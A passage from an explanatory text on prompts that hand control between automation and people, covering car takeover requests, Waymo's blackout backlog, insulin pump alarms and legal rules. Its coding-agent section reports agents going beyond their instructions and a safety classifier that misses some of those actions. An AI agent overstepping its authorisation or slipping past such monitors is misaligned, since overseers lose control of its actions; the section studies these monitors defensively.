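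How much the prompt should explain depends on how long the driver has to take over. A single picture or the word "Roadworks" is probably enough when there are seven seconds left, while 36 seconds allows a full sentence. The car can also leave the reason on the display after the driver has taken over, so that a driver who acted before reading it can still find out why.

### Text, graphics and automatic loading

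A prompt asking for consent to a complicated change has to let people compare the proposal with the present situation. In a 1999 experiment, Olson and Sarter varied whether a clearance from air traffic control appeared as text or as a graphic, and whether the system loaded it into the flight computer automatically, which is called "data link gating".

The format of the prompt probably matters. A pilot at 7,000 feet who reads "descend to 9,000 feet" has to remember the present height to notice the mistake. A drawing of the flight path would make the mistake obvious, because the supposed descent would go upwards. But if a runway change deletes height restrictions, a drawing of the new route won't show that they are gone. The display would have to show the old and new plans together and mark the deletions.

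Automatic loading saves typing and prevents typing errors, but it can leave pilots knowing less about what their aircraft is doing. Making pilots type everything again would be a crude remedy because it adds work when they are already busy.

A better design might load the clearance as a draft, list everything it would change, and apply it only when the pilot accepts. A car that proposes leaving the motorway early could likewise display "12 minutes later, charging stop cancelled" beside the new route, which would at least give the driver a chance to object to losing the stop.

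### Defaults, order and urgent wording

Many people accept whatever option a form has already selected. In a 2003 experiment, Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein asked people whether they would be organ donors. About twice as many agreed when being a donor was the default as when they had to opt in. Those people were under no time pressure, so a driver with ten seconds to answer has even more reason to press the highlighted button.

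This weakens the case for asking, and the comparison between asking and acting alone in the previous section can be extended to show by how much. Suppose a share s of people accept the machine's highlighted proposal without thinking, and the rest judge it as before. Asking is then better than acting alone only if

q × d × H > (1 − q) × f × K + c / (1 − s)

Only the last term is new. The other symbols mean the same as before, except that d and f now describe only the people who consider the proposal. If half the people press the button without thinking, the burden of asking counts double, and if 90% do, it counts ten times as much, because the machine still interrupts everyone but only some of them check its proposal.

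Highlighting a default option helps people who have no strong opinion if the option is safe and easy to reverse, such as waiting behind a parked car. The designer should avoid highlighting an option that needs a careful look first, such as moving into the oncoming lane.

The highlighted option should also match what the system will do if the person doesn't answer. If "Take over" is highlighted but the car stops when the countdown ends, a driver may assume that doing nothing means agreeing to drive. For the same reason, a car should never treat a driver's silence as consent to take over the steering.

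The order of the options can also influence people's answers. Survey researchers have found that respondents tend to favour the first options in a list they read and the last in a list they hear. If drivers behave similarly, they could choose one option when they read a prompt on a screen and the other when they hear the same prompt through a loudspeaker. A carmaker could check this cheaply in a simulator by reversing the order for half the participants.

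Urgent wording and colours mainly make people act sooner, as the red light did on the test track. This helps when the right action is obvious, like braking, but hurry may lead to a worse decision when the driver has to choose between lanes. The plain signals in the 2026 simulator experiment produced fast but abrupt driving. Using "Take over NOW" for a motorway exit two kilometres away speeds up a response that isn't urgent and leaves the designer no stronger wording for an emergency.

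### Tesla's prompts to switch automation on

A prompt can also steer people towards more automation. *Elon Musk is monitoring your yawns and blinks* (Morris, 2023) describes the drowsiness warning Tesla has offered since 2023 as a sound and a message on the touchscreen. According to EVMagz, software version 2025.32.3 added messages that invite people driving by hand to turn on Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's supervised Level 2 system. One message tells drivers that the car is drifting in its lane and suggests letting FSD help. Another, for tired drivers, reads "Drowsiness detected. Stay focused with FSD". EVMagz attributes the wording to @greentheonly, a researcher who looks for hidden features in Tesla's software.

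Topka (2025), who directs defect investigations at the US regulator NHTSA, objected in a message to Tesla that the feature promotes FSD to people who may not be able to supervise it. She asked Tesla to explain by 30 September 2025 how the feature is consistent with its own manuals, which require drivers to stay attentive and keep their hands on the wheel.

The criticism continued in September 2026, when Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi wrote to the US transport secretary about people sleeping in moving Teslas. *House Democrat urges US action over sleeping Tesla drivers* (Shepardson, 2026) reports that he cited 43 videos collected by NBC News, 17 of them from 2026. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật*, a Vietnamese report on the same letter, adds that he criticised the drowsiness message for encouraging tired drivers to switch FSD on. The videos don't show that the message caused anyone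 to fall asleep, since people had slept in automated cars long before it existed.

The prompt has some merit, because a car that is drifting out of its lane is in immediate danger, and for the next minute FSD may well steer better than a drowsy person. A commentary quoted by CleanTechnica (2025) says some people see the messages as a step towards "proactive safety", though it also calls them a subtle contradiction.

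The objection to the prompt is much stronger over a longer drive. FSD depends on a driver who notices its mistakes, and a drowsy driver is unlikely to notice them. Switching it on also takes away steering, which kept the driver occupied, and leaves only monitoring, which even alert people do badly. FSD therefore can't keep the driver focused, and the prompt "Stay focused with FSD" is misleading.

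The prompt also leaves out the best option, which is to stop and rest. A car could offer "You seem tired. Rest area in 5 km" and set the route if the driver agrees. If the car switches on its assistance at all, it should do so only to get the driver to that stop. The designer can't count on a drowsy driver to think of an option that isn't on the screen.

### Confirming who is driving

After the person answers the prompt, the person and the car still have to confirm which of them is driving. When one pilot hands control to another, the first says so, the second replies that they have taken it, and the first confirms again. Similarly, a car can keep steering until the driver holds the wheel and presses the buttons, then announce that the driver has control.

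The assessors in the study by Bazilinskyy and colleagues could tell who was driving only from the screen colour, which was blue for the system and white for the assessor. One pressed the buttons while the screen was changing, thought the car hadn't reacted, and decided to wait a second next time. Another said he checked from time to time whether he or the car was driving. The assessors were experts, and each had practised with the screen on the way to the traffic jam, so mode confusion would probably be more common among drivers who rarely use the system.

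A car should acknowledge a button press immediately, even if the change takes another second, and display the new mode in words such as "You are driving", because drivers need training to interpret a signal like a white screen. If the change fails, for instance because the driver pressed only one button, the car should say "The car is still driving" and keep the request active. Wrongly believing that the car is steering is more dangerous than wrongly believing that it isn't, so the confirmation that the driver has control should include a sound or a vibration as well as text.

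A driver who knows they are in control may still handle the car badly. *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that uses the driver's first steering and pedal movements to continually update estimates of how accurately the driver judges distances, how strongly they react to approaching objects, and how delayed their actions are. In tests with 41 people, it predicted more dangerous takeovers than versions that didn't adapt, and predicted them earlier. A car with such a model could keep its emergency braking ready for the first few seconds after the display changes to "You are driving".

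## What happens when prompts are frequent or arrive together

A clear prompt with a countdown and sensible options can still fail because of the other prompts around it. A driver who gets a takeover request at every patch of faded lane markings may stop reading the requests. Psychologists call this habituation, in which people respond less and less to a repeated signal that rarely matters. At a driverless taxi company, remote assistants may read every request carefully and still fall behind because hundreds of cars need help at once.

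Extra staff would shorten the assistants' backlog but wouldn't help a driver who has stopped reading prompts. A fuller explanation in each prompt might regain the driver's attention, but it would lengthen the backlog if each request took longer to read.

### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, posted three days later, they sometimes also ask staff for confirmation before crossing. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but requests came in faster than staff could answer them, and cars waiting for an answer added to the congestion.

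Waymo (2026) gave California's Public Utilities Commission a fuller timeline in January. Some signals were dark by noon, but the cars had no notable trouble with them for the first few hours. Requests rose far above their usual level at about 5 pm, and the company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more, and more than 96% of these ended with the car driving on by itself. Some cars were stuck in ordinary traffic or behind another vehicle, so we can't tell how many stops the backlog caused.

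*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) counts 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. Incidents were most frequent from 6 to 8 pm, after the service was suspended. Empty cars still had to park or return to a depot, and many probably met more dark signals on the way. The true number is likely to be higher, because city staff had more urgent work than writing reports.

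The blackout also created a queue on Waymo's hotline for first responders. Emergency dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. One dispatcher was on the line for 53 minutes. The dispatchers knew which cars were blocking fire engines and ambulances and could have told Waymo which to free first.

Waymo said it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution in its early days and was now adjusting them to the size of its fleet. By the time of the January filing, staff could mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces requests. Waymo had also added an alert for sudden increases in requests about dark signals. Such an alert might have helped on the day, because the outage had lasted about five hours before the surge.

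San Francisco's supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised and said the surge in requests had slowed its responses to its cars and on the hotline. Waymo said it had since created a system to handle the most important problems first. It declined to disclose how many remote operators it has relative to the size of its fleet, so outsiders can't work out how large a surge it could handle now. The authority also reports that more than 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but it seems to have confused the number of stops with the number of cars. The supervisors gathered evidence from the company and the city, but the hearing was not a technical investigation.

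Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cause appeared to be an "operational management failure" and not a fault in the cars' software. The two are hard to separate here because the software determines how often a car requests confirmation, and Waymo had kept a cautious setting from when it had fewer cars.

### How a backlog grows

Suppose a company has 20 remote assistants who each answer one request in 30 seconds. Together they clear 40 requests a minute. If 60 arrive every minute, the backlog grows by 20 a minute:

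backlog = (requests per minute − answers per minute) × minutes

After ten minutes, 200 cars are waiting. A car that joins the queue at that point waits 200 / 40 = 5 minutes for an answer that takes half a minute to give. If the surge then ends and only 20 requests a minute arrive, the assistants need another ten minutes to clear the queue.

At 35 requests a minute, the same staff would have no lasting backlog. A backlog keeps growing only when requests exceed 40 a minute, which may be why Waymo's cars coped for hours and then quickly got stuck.

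Waiting cars can also create more requests. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed from pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. He suggests, while calling it speculation, that a poor system for sorting and assigning requests could produce delays that feed on themselves. If every ten waiting cars in the example caused one extra request a minute, the backlog after t minutes would be

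backlog = 200 × (e^(0.1t) − 1)

This gives about 344 waiting cars after ten minutes instead of 200. The growth can't continue for long, because the fleet has a limited number of cars and a waiting car doesn't usually send another request. However, most of the fleet would be standing still by the time the growth ended.

If the assistants answer requests in the order they arrive, a car blocking a junction waits as long as one in a quiet side street. Answering the blocking car first may let several others move without help, though it doesn't reduce the amount of work.

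### Why average demand is misleading

Suppose the company has 800 cars and each needs help every 40 minutes on average, which makes 20 requests a minute. If the cars need help for unrelated reasons, the number of requests in a minute follows a Poisson distribution, the usual model for independent events. More than 40 requests would then arrive in only about one minute in 39,000, or roughly once a month, so 20 assistants would seem to be plenty.

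During a blackout the cars all need help for the same reason. If each car reaches a dark signal every four minutes and asks for confirmation at 30% of them, the fleet sends

800 / 4 × 0.30 = 60 requests a minute

One five-hour blackout of this kind would raise the yearly average from 20 requests a minute to about 20.02, so a manager who planned staffing from that average would not notice it.

The company could employ 30 assistants instead of 20, but half of its staff would be enough on most days, and a larger fleet or a wider blackout would overwhelm 30 as well. Having the cars ask less often would be cheaper. If they asked at 15% of dark signals, only 30 requests a minute would arrive and no lasting backlog would form.

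When prompts share a cause, many cars also need the same information. Once somebody has established that the power is out in a district, no assistant should have to work it out again for each car. Waymo can now avoid this repetition by marking a region as blacked out.

Whether asking is worthwhile depends on the probability of getting an answer in time. In a fleet, that probability depends on how many other cars are asking as well as on the person who answers. A car that can normally expect a reply within seconds should probably do something other than ask when 200 requests are ahead of it. An assistant with 200 requests waiting is also under pressure to hurry, and a wrong answer can be worse than a late one, as the school-bus case in Austin showed.

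### Insulin pumps that keep asking for help

The better evidence on habituation comes from devices that people use day and night. Automated insulin pumps for people with type 1 diabetes use readings from a glucose sensor to adjust the background supply of insulin. When the pump lacks something it needs, such as a recent sensor calibration, it may leave its automatic mode. The user then has to fix the problem and manage the insulin in the meantime.

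These exits are common at first. Children and adolescents in *10-Day structured initiation protocol from multiple daily injection to hybrid closed-loop system* had 8.4 exits a week in the first two weeks and 4.2 a week in the third month. They also calibrated the sensor about four times a day. The exits may have become rarer because families learned what the pump needed.

Alarms can be frequent at night as well. *Frequency and Causes of Nocturnal Alarms in Youth and Young Adults* (2023) followed 76 people aged 7 to 24 who were starting to use an early automated pump. With the automatic mode off, they averaged 3.3 alarms between 10 pm and 6 am. In the two weeks after they switched it on, they averaged 5.4, or one about every hour and a half. Only about a quarter of the alarms were specific to the automation, and the rest came from the sensor and the pump itself. Alarms became less frequent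 over the following months, but participants were also using the system less, so the decline isn't necessarily an improvement.

The review *Closed-loop systems* cites studies of Medtronic's MiniMed 670G, the first pump of this kind to get US approval, in which 33% of adults stopped using the automation within 12 months and 30% of children within six. The main reasons included sensor errors, the work of calibrating, and too many alarms. In *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes*, a smaller share stopped (10 of 71 children). But the time the children spent in automatic mode fell from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months, so people can use a feature less without giving it up.

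Medtronic designed its next pump to leave automatic mode less often. In a trial of 157 people (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022, *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System*), the pump left automatic mode 1.2 times a week, and participants spent 94.9% of the time in that mode. In the older pump's trials, the typical share was between 76% and 88%, depending on age. *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* reports 0.9 exits a week among 4,120 ordinary users, who started more than half of these exits themselves.

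These studies didn't assign people to one pump or the other, and the newer pump also automates more of glucose control, which is a good reason to keep using it. Several of the trial's authors worked for Medtronic. Still, the results fit the reasons people gave for quitting, and they suggest that people are more likely to keep using a device that requires less of them.

People who keep using the pump may stop responding to its alarms. Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026), in *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes. Among the 515 who used automated pumps, 49% had alarms several times a day, and about 36% often or always ignored them. Among people with only a glucose sensor, the figures were 32% and 20%. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for age, which explains part of how people treat alarms.

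Ignoring an alarm can be sensible when an automated pump is already correcting a high glucose reading. But a person who has learned to ignore alarms about high readings might also ignore one about a blocked insulin tube, which the pump can't fix by itself. The survey didn't record which alarms people ignored, and only 18% of those invited took part. Most users of automated pumps (68%) said the alarms were often or always an important safety feature, so people can value alarms and still not act on them.

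### Software agents that ask permission

A coding agent is a program that uses an AI model to write and change software, partly by running commands on the user's computer. A bad command can delete work or publish a password, so developers have had their agents ask the user first. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users of its agent, Claude Code, approved 93% of these requests. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the figure at 97%. Many users had also found ways to avoid the requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks.

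Anthropic also commissioned an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more prompts.

Habituation would produce that decline, but some of it may occur because testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had nothing to lose. People probably take more care with their own files, but they also see far more prompts in a month than the testers saw in one session.

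Anthropic's alternative, auto mode, sorts the agent's actions by risk. The agent may read and search files without a check. It may also edit files inside the project unchecked, because the user can undo those changes. A second AI model, the classifier, checks most other actions, such as running commands or contacting websites. It first makes a quick yes-or-no judgement that leans towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flags. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the agent goes back to asking for approval.

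The classifier blocked 937 (89%) of the dangerous commands that the testers saw. It caught 800 that the testers had approved, while the testers caught only six that it had missed. Requiring approval from both would have raised the share of blocked commands from 89.0% to 89.6%, while keeping all the interruptions.

Real mistakes by agents are harder to catch than commands planted in an experiment. In an earlier test, the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions. Anthropic found that in most of the misses it examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to tidy up a set of changes doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite a project's shared history.

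Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, but it still recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar mode called Auto-review, so the move away from asking about every action isn't limited to one company. Anthropic's figures are about its own product, and the company has a commercial interest in agents that run for hours without stopping.

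### What a high approval rate can show

A user who approves 97% of requests may still be reading them carefully. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, 30 of which are dangerous. A careful user who refuses exactly those 30 has the same approval rate as a careless user who refuses 30 at random and catches only about one of the dangerous ones.

In the symbols of the earlier comparison between a person's choices and a machine's, where q is the share of bad proposals, d the chance that a person rejects a bad one and f the chance that they reject a good one,

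approval rate = (1 − q) × (1 − f) + q × (1 − d)

Nobody can calculate d, which is what matters for safety, from the rate alone. The rise from 93% to 97% is ambiguous too, because users may have become less careful, the agent may have made fewer bad requests, or the two figures may cover different groups of users. To estimate d, somebody has to plant bad requests, as in the experiment with the testers, or review approved requests afterwards.

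When users approve 97% of requests, they approve about 32 for each one they refuse, so a prompt rarely changes anything. If one request in 1,000 is dangerous and each takes five seconds to read, a careful user spends about 83 minutes reading to find one dangerous command. Skipping the text is a predictable response to this design, and telling people to read more carefully is unlikely to help for long.

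Users approve plans less readily than individual commands. When Claude Code presents a plan for a whole task, they reject it 39% of the time. They may reject a plan simply because they want to change it, so this doesn't mean that they catch 39% of dangers. But it suggests that people engage more with a single question about what they want than with dozens of questions about individual commands.

### Ways to ask less

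Each way of reducing the number of prompts removes a chance for somebody to notice a mistake.

| Way to ask less | Example | Risk it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Don't ask about changes that are easy to undo | An agent edits files inside its project | The designer may misjudge what people can undo, or nobody may notice the change in time |
| Ask once for many cases | Staff mark a district as blacked out | One wrong answer affects every car there |
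| Remember earlier answers | The user chooses "don't ask again" | The permission outlasts the situation it was meant for |
| Let other software check | A classifier reviews commands | It misses some dangerous actions, and no person sees them |
| Remove the reason for asking | A pump needs fewer calibrations | People get less practice for the exits that remain |
| Silence minor alarms | A glucose alarm only vibrates at night | The user may sleep through one that matters |

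Removing the reason for asking looks like the best of these options, because it reduces the person's work and takes nothing else away. But it worsens the out-of-the-loop problem, so clear instructions with each request matter more as requests become rarer.

Silencing alarms works only if the user can tell which ones are important. In *Training and Support for Hybrid Closed-Loop Therapy*, clinicians advise people to keep safety alarms, such as those for low glucose, and give them a different sound from the rest.

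Permissions that people give to save time are often far too broad. According to Anthropic, many users had set rules that let the agent run any program in a common language such as Python, which in practice lets it do almost anything. Auto mode ignores such rules while it is on. A safer design would limit each permission to one kind of action in one project.

When requests arrive together, the most useful remedy is to ask once for many cases, but this also has the widest consequences because one answer applies to them all. During the San Francisco blackout, police officers directed traffic at some junctions. A car told only that its district had no power would treat such a junction as a four-way stop, and might drive out against an officer's signal. The car therefore still has to look for exceptions and ask about them, which takes much less of the assistants' time than asking about every dark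 signal.

When an assistant has told one car how to pass the cones at motorway roadworks, the operator could send that answer to the next fifty cars instead of handling a separate request from each. But the workers may move the cones or reopen the lane, so the answer should expire after a few minutes, or as soon as a car's sensor data contradicts it.

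## What happens when nobody answers, and who is responsible

Every prompt needs a default action in case nobody answers in time, as when a car's driver is asleep or a robotaxi is at the back of a long queue for help. A car at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in every second it waits, and if its designer hasn't chosen a default, it will carry on in a mode that is about to stop working.

Also, the car often can't tell why the driver hasn't answered. The driver may not have noticed the request, may be thinking about it, or may have decided that the car is managing well. The default has to be acceptable in all of these cases.

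| Default | When it suits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the present mode | The question was optional, such as whether to overtake | The car reaches its limit anyway |
| Slow down | An answer may still come, or the limit depends on speed, as in fog | Faster traffic behind |
| Stop in the lane | The car can't steer reliably, or can't get to the side | A collision from behind, and a blocked road |
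| Stop on the hard shoulder | The car can still see and steer, and there is a shoulder | Changing lanes with a fault, and later rejoining the traffic |
| Call a remote assistant | The car can wait safely | The assistant is busy or the connection fails |

A car can go through several of these in turn. Before the motorway roadworks, it could slow down while it waits, try to reach the hard shoulder, and stop in its lane only if it can't. Sometimes slowing down is enough. *Designing Safe Transition Phases with Minimal Risk Maneuvers of Automated Vehicles* (Karakaya, 2024) describes an industry proposal for a Level 3 system that normally drives at up to 130 km/h and can continue at 80 km/h when its abilities are limited. Calling an assistant can't be the only default, because the assistant may not answer either, as in the San Francisco blackout.

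### Where to stop

The Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium, an industry group, distinguishes parking outside the traffic lanes from stopping in the car's path in *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019). It prefers parking, but a car can't reach the side of the road with a broken axle and shouldn't try to if its sensors give conflicting readings.

If the main power supply fails in stop-and-go traffic, the backup may run out before the car reaches the side of the road, although on an open road the car would have reached it in time. The consortium therefore wants every car to be able to make a controlled stop at all times and to stay in place without power.

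Speed matters mainly because of the drivers approaching the stopped car from behind. A driver who reacts in 1.5 seconds and brakes at 6 metres per second squared needs about 140 metres to stop from 120 km/h, but 37 metres from 50 km/h. Kröger and Brettin (2026), in *Automated vehicles*, therefore consider a stop in a motorway lane much more dangerous than one in a town, where drivers are also more used to stationary vehicles. They think the hard shoulder usually carries the least risk, though that risk is not always acceptable.

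Once the car has stopped in a lane, somebody has to decide whether to leave it there or let it limp to the shoulder. A rough rule is to leave it there if

n × p × t < m

- n is the number of vehicles that come up behind each minute.
- p is the chance that each of them hits the stopped car.
- t is the number of minutes until help arrives.
- m is the chance that moving the car causes a collision.

Suppose 20 vehicles a minute come up behind a stopped car, each with a one in 10,000 chance of hitting it, so the risk grows by about 0.2% a minute. If moving carries a 1% risk, the car should move unless help will arrive within five minutes. If a steering fault raises the risk of moving to 5%, the limit becomes 25 minutes. With only one vehicle a minute and a 1% risk of moving, the car could wait 100 minutes, although drivers on a quiet road at night may be less likely to notice it in time. These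 numbers are invented, and the rule ignores the smaller risk of standing on the shoulder, but the example shows why no single stopping place is always the safest.

In Kröger and Brettin's scheme, a remote operator decides whether to move the stopped car. The connection may drop halfway through the move and leave the car in a worse place, or the car may swerve because of the original fault. The operator also relies mostly on data from the car's own sensors, which may be what failed. Under German and Swiss rules, the car proposes manoeuvres and the operator checks them and accepts one, so a car that stopped because nobody answered has to ask for consent again.

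Kröger and Brettin based their analysis on expert judgement rather than accident data. They used a list of nearly 30 reasons for stopping and held two brainstorming sessions, in which at most eight participants worked through five of those reasons. The sessions exposed a gap in the rules, which describe in some detail how a car should reach a minimal risk condition but barely cover how it should leave one. Kröger and Brettin suggest that a car perhaps shouldn't drive itself on stretches where it has no acceptable place to stop. On that view, the choice of default limits where the automation can operate, even if the car could otherwise drive there.

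### The harm a stopped car does to others

A stop in a town is less likely to cause a serious crash, but more likely to be in somebody's way. *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects eleven publicly documented incidents from news reports, a California legislative hearing and San Francisco's submissions to regulators. It labels each incident as a failure of perception (recognising what is there), planning (choosing what to do) or control (carrying it out), and seven incidents have two labels. Control appears in seven incidents, planning in six and perception in five.

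The most common harm is blocked traffic. In 2023, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets, and couldn't clear the road. Other robotaxis stopped in front of buses and trams. *Understanding and addressing the resistance towards autonomous vehicles (AVs)* (2023) quotes a member of the public who saw a robotaxi block a city bus, whose driver let passengers off, including elderly and disabled people.

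Stopped cars also obstruct emergency services. After a shooting in Austin in early 2026 that killed three people and put 14 in hospital, a robotaxi reportedly stopped in front of an ambulance crew's vehicle, and first responders had to steer it away by hand.

Tandon and colleagues' concern for the robotaxi's own passengers is mainly accessibility. For example, a car may stop beside a wheelchair ramp without recognising that building equipment is blocking it. None of their eleven incidents is about a passenger stranded by a stop. This is probably a gap in the collection, since a person stuck in a stationary car on a fast road is clearly in danger.

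The clearest support for their argument comes from a storm in Austin. Several robotaxis pulled over because of the weather, as their designers intended. Stopping was sensible, but some stopped in poor places and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp.

Other incidents fit the argument less well. One car was driving at night without headlights, another drove through emergency scenes, and one of the vehicles was a food delivery robot. Tandon and colleagues also include a San Francisco incident in which a robotaxi dragged a pedestrian after a human driver had hit her, and they blame the robotaxi's sudden stop. But Cruise, which operated the car, later recalled its fleet because the software could make a car pull over after a collision when it should have stayed still. For that pedestrian, stopping in the lane would have been the right default because trying to reach the side was dangerous.

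Tandon and colleagues acknowledge that their sample is small and that companies and public bodies report incidents inconsistently, with no central register. They hope the sample is representative, but nobody could establish that without such a register. Five of the eleven incidents come from a single hearing in 2024. The sample also does not count stops that harmed nobody, so it can show that stopping causes harm but not how often, or whether driving on would have been worse.

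They mainly propose that cars should interpret signals from people outside, such as a police officer waving them on. One gesture-recognition system they cite was right almost 97% of the time and took about 0.6 seconds, though only under controlled conditions. With such a system, the car in the ambulance case could have taken an answer from someone outside when no one inside was driving.

### What occupants do while the car is stopping

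Most people in Karakaya's experiments at the Technical University of Munich took some action during a minimal risk manoeuvre, although designers of these manoeuvres tend to imagine a passive occupant.

In one simulator study, 56 people rode in a car that drove itself in the right-hand lane of a motorway. When it met an obstacle, the car announced that it would stop, either in its lane or on the hard shoulder, which it could do without help. About 64% of participants intervened in at least one of the two manoeuvres, on average six seconds after the announcement. When the left lane was free, nearly all of those who intervened used it to overtake. Four of them collided with traffic approaching from behind.

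Their main reason was that they disagreed with the plan. In an earlier study, Karakaya showed 49 people videos of possible manoeuvres, and only about 12% chose stopping in the lane when the car was in the right-hand lane. People who are used to driving round obstacles apparently see little point in stopping behind them.

For half of the 56 participants, the pedals had no effect and the steering wheel resisted turning. This didn't significantly reduce the number of people who intervened, and it led to more dangerous events. Some participants forced the wheel around and entered the next lane with no way to brake or accelerate. A car that partly blocks its driver may be more dangerous than one that lets the driver take over.

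A display that recommended an action worked better in another simulator experiment, with 36 people. About 73% intervened at least once. When other vehicles occupied the next lane, the display reduced the share of people who moved left anyway from 70% to 21%, and more of them stopped on the shoulder instead.

Knowing about the fallback may make people less careful. Karakaya cites an experiment in which three of the 14 drivers who had been told that their car could perform a minimal risk manoeuvre crashed, compared with one of the 14 who hadn't. The groups are far too small to be conclusive, but a prompt that says the car will stop by itself if nobody answers could have the same effect.

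The danger also continues after the car stops. Most participants who let it stop then pulled out to the left at low speed to get around the obstacle, though the hard shoulder would have been safer.

Karakaya also put 35 people in the position of other drivers. They coped best when the automated car stopped on the shoulder, less well when it swerved left, and worst when it stopped in its lane. So the occupants' instinct to go round the obstacle makes some sense, but it becomes dangerous when they don't check that the lane is free.

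Karakaya's "Transition Protocol" has the car ask the driver to take over only if the next lane is free. The car then recommends overtaking and gives the driver at least five seconds to take over. If the lane isn't free, the car blocks the controls completely where possible and stops on the shoulder if it can. This avoids asking people to take over when they are likely to do the wrong thing, but complete blocking leaves nobody able to correct the car if its sensors have missed something.

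The participants were mostly young men, with a mean age below 30 in every study, and they drove in good weather in a simulator, where a crash couldn't hurt them. Drivers on real roads may be more cautious or more alarmed. Even if they intervened half as often, a designer couldn't treat silence in the first few seconds as a sign that the occupant won't intervene.

### When responsibility passes to the driver

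Complete blocking would also be hard to reconcile with German law. The German federal government's *Bericht über die Ergebnisse der Evaluation der Regelungen zum automatisierten Fahren* (2021), which evaluates rules adopted in 2017, lists the technical conditions for letting a driver look away. Two of them are that the driver can override or switch off the automation at any time, and that the car can recognise when the driver has to take over and signal this far enough in advance.

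The person who switches the automation on remains the driver in law even while the car is steering, according to the statute's text in *§§ 1*, from the legal publisher Haufe. Responsibility therefore doesn't pass to them at a particular moment. While the automation is on, they may turn away from the road, but must stay alert enough to resume control without delay when the car asks, or when it should be obvious to them that the conditions for using the automation no longer hold.

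"Without delay" means without culpable hesitation, which courts have to judge case by case. The law doesn't specify how many seconds the driver has to respond or how much time the car must allow. While the law was still a draft, the German federation of consumer organisations (vzbv) objected in *Rechtssicher Fahren mit automatisierten Fahrzeugen* (2017) that nothing defined when a request is timely.

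Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* protects the person in the driving seat, called the "user-in-charge", from prosecution for the way the car drives while an authorised system is driving. A company, the authorised self-driving entity, is responsible for the driving instead, as the law firm Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains. Parliament left this part of the Act for ministers to bring into force later.

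The protection ends when the car has issued a transition demand and the transition period, the time allowed for taking over, has run out. The driver stays protected, however, if the offence results from the car's failure, in breach of its authorisation, to deal safely with a driver who doesn't respond. A sleeping driver would lose the general immunity when the period ended, but would not be liable if the car then drove into the cones when it should have stopped.

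| Moment | UK: liability for how the car is driven | Germany: the driver's duty |
|---|---|---|
| Before a request | Protected | Stay alert enough to respond |
| During the time allowed | Protected while the car is still driving | Take over without culpable hesitation |
| Afterwards, with no response | Liable as a driver, unless the car handles the silence unsafely | In breach if the hesitation was culpable |
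| After taking over | Liable as a driver, with some protection for what the car caused | Drive as usual |

British law protects the driver when an offence results from something the car did before the handover. The driver loses this protection if their own driving afterwards also contributed to the offence and fell below the standard of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". That phrase should let a court consider how suddenly the driver had to act.

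Anyone who relies on the immunity must prove that they were the user-in-charge and that the transition period hadn't ended. For the exception about unsafe handling, they only need to produce enough evidence to raise the issue, and the prosecution must then disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. Much of this evidence will be in the car's records of when it signalled and what it did next, so drivers will need access to those records.

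The Act also limits what a car may demand of its driver. Section 7 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* requires ministers to set rules designed to secure five things, as far as they consider practicable:

- Anyone who may legally be the user-in-charge can perceive the demand, including people with disabilities.
- The period is long enough to prepare to take control and then take it.
- The car keeps driving safely and legally in the meantime.
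- The car alerts the driver again when the period ends.
- The car deals safely with a driver who hasn't taken over.

*The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, by barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, interprets these conditions as an attempt to reduce the risk that a disengaged person is in no state to take over safely. UN Regulation 157 sets a fixed minimum of ten seconds, whereas Section 7 states a purpose and leaves the length of time to later rules.

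### China's requirement to watch the driver

China's mandatory national standard GB 44721-2026 instead requires a Level 3 system to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, according to *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测* (蔺, 2026), a Beijing newspaper report. The industry ministry published the standard on 4 August 2026, and it is due to apply from 1 July 2027. It covers cars, buses and lorries with Level 3 and Level 4 systems, but not automated parking.

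The system must also be at least as safe as a competent and attentive human driver. The standard specifies when the car must start its minimal risk strategy and how to carry it out. Manufacturers must explain the system's limits to users, including when the user's role changes. Independent laboratories will check the cars with simulations, track tests and road tests.

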